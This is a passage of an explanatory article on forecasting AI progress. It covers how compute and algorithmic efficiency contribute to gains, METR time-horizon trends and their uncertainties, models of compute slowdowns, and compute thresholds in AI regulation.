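Ege Erdil, who helped to refit the Chinchilla formula, has observed that resources and efficiency often contribute about equally to progress. Erdil and a colleague estimated that better algorithms accounted for 40% of progress in computer vision between 2012 and 2022, and compute and data for the rest. In chess, Erdil estimates that Stockfish 8 would have reached about 3000 Elo on a 1997 home computer, compared with about 2500 for programs of the time. On 2015 hardware it would have reached 3400, so better software added about 500 points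 and faster hardware about 400.

Erdil's tentative explanation is that people spend money wherever it brings the most progress. In a simple model of this, each factor's share of progress is proportional to its return on investment, so equal shares imply similar returns. The chess figures, however, depend on changing the software first. When hippke changed the hardware first, by running an old program on a modern computer, hardware was credited with only 23% of the progress.

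For language models, compute has grown 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, which puts efficiency's share of progress at 44%. Other estimates vary widely. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists 35% and 5–40%, Epoch AI's guess that efficiency grows 10-fold a year implies 62%, and Whitfill's first-pass correction implies 8%. Equal shares are a reasonable first guess for an unfamiliar field, but they describe a period when both compute and efficiency were growing.

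### How the starting date changes a forecast

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It also gave doubling times for the time horizon over three periods, which imply very different horizons a year after Opus 4.5.

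| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The longest forecast is nearly five times the shortest, although all three trends come from the same table. The trends plot horizons against release dates rather than compute, so none of them is a compute scaling law. Anyone who extends one assumes that compute, training methods and the software around the models will together keep producing gains at the past rate.

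In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how she was misled by relying on the long trend. When Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her forecasts, she already thought they were much too conservative. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had come out, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

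These measurements are uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the result for a strong model depends partly on a few failures at easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have done better. Its few failures on these tasks made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point of 50% success towards longer tasks. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours.

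METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. All three forecasts in the table are above that limit, so those tasks couldn't have shown which was right.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. But if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

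Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the fast trend since 2024 probably includes some easy doublings. They can't explain all of it, because horizons also rose above the 30-minute mark, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5 during 2025.

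METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

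Naam makes a related objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that models could do at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months is a short window for a trend, but a gap between tests and real work is plausible because METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, which isn't true of most jobs.

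### Reasons to expect slower or faster progress

Toby Ord's case for expecting slower AI progress starts with the growth in compute behind past gains. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. Progress has looked steady over time because developers kept multiplying their budgets, which they can't do once money, electricity or chips run short.

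Ord argues that better algorithms don't change this, because they only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor. That is true of improvements that help equally at every scale, but a design with a larger scaling exponent makes each further tenfold increase in compute more valuable. Ord also acknowledges that the economic value of AI could grow much faster than its test scores, and that systems might become good enough to improve themselves.

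Ord's later argument about how much compute reinforcement learning requires gives another reason to expect AI progress to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* applies similar reasoning to METR's data. It estimates that time horizons are growing about 10-fold a year, up from 3-fold before 2024, and forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute.

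Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but was very uncertain about that share.

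If METR is right, a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the acceleration. But the size of the acceleration depends on the baseline, and METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most useful.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen more steadily. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The difference may come from the choice of models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the company's unreleased models rules out that reading, in thezvi's view, and raises the estimated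 speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

### What happens if compute growth slows?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They also assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so that in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to the growth rate of experimental compute. If a developer increases both kinds of compute together, then

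growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's past. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models would not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

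If this theory is correct, then for the invented index above, the forecasts in the first row are more likely to be right, and progress stops if compute stops growing. Better designs still matter, but developers need more and more compute to find them. Whitfill and colleagues therefore rely on an assumption to separate the effects of compute and design, because the two can't be separated using the historical data.

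They tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. Horizons rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The curves flattened somewhat at the highest compute, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this improved the fit. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the test can't show whether progress in algorithms really depends on experimental compute alone.

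That assumption rules out AI systems speeding up research by doing more of the work, which METR believes is already happening at Anthropic. If research labour also matters, algorithms could keep improving, though more slowly, when compute growth slows, as long as the supply of labour keeps growing.

The forecast also depends on the choice of trend. If a month of work is 160 hours, Opus 4.5's horizon has to double about five times to reach it. That would happen in mid-2028 if the doubling time is 196 days, but early in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, if it is 89 days.

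*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that limits on compute, whether from energy, chips or regulation, could also slow progress in algorithms, because scale-dependent improvements need large compute budgets.

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could raise expected progress at constant compute as well as lower it. In its comparison, which uses an earlier version of the paper's results, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute budgets, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute constant therefore lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

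The argument for raising the forecast is that each level of compute may make different improvements possible. Past progress at 10^18 FLOP would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10^27 or 10^32. Even if compute stopped growing at one of those levels, they might still have many improvements to discover there. Nobody can measure how many such improvements exist, so the argument mainly widens the range of reasonable forecasts.

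### Rules that use compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can apply such a rule before anyone has tested the model, but models just below the threshold become more capable as designs improve.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has criticised compute thresholds, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, and developers can improve a model after its main training or give it more compute when it answers.

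Scale-dependent improvements weaken this objection somewhat, because they help small training runs less than large ones. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, so it also calls for restricting research into algorithms. If most past gains depended on growing budgets, the cap alone would hold capabilities back for longer. If efficiency doubled every 8 months, a run at the cap would after five years match one that takes about 1.8×10^26 FLOP today, compared with about 2.5×10^25 FLOP if it doubled every 13 months.

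Forethought is more sceptical of plans that let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research. Larger budgets make it easier to spot algorithmic improvements that depend on scale, since even a crude implementation of a much better method will beat a carefully tuned old one.

A regulator could lower a threshold each year to keep pace with better designs, but would need to know how fast efficiency improves. Over five years, the threshold would have to fall by nearly half if efficiency improved 13% a year, but by a factor of 100,000 if it improved 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI guesses.
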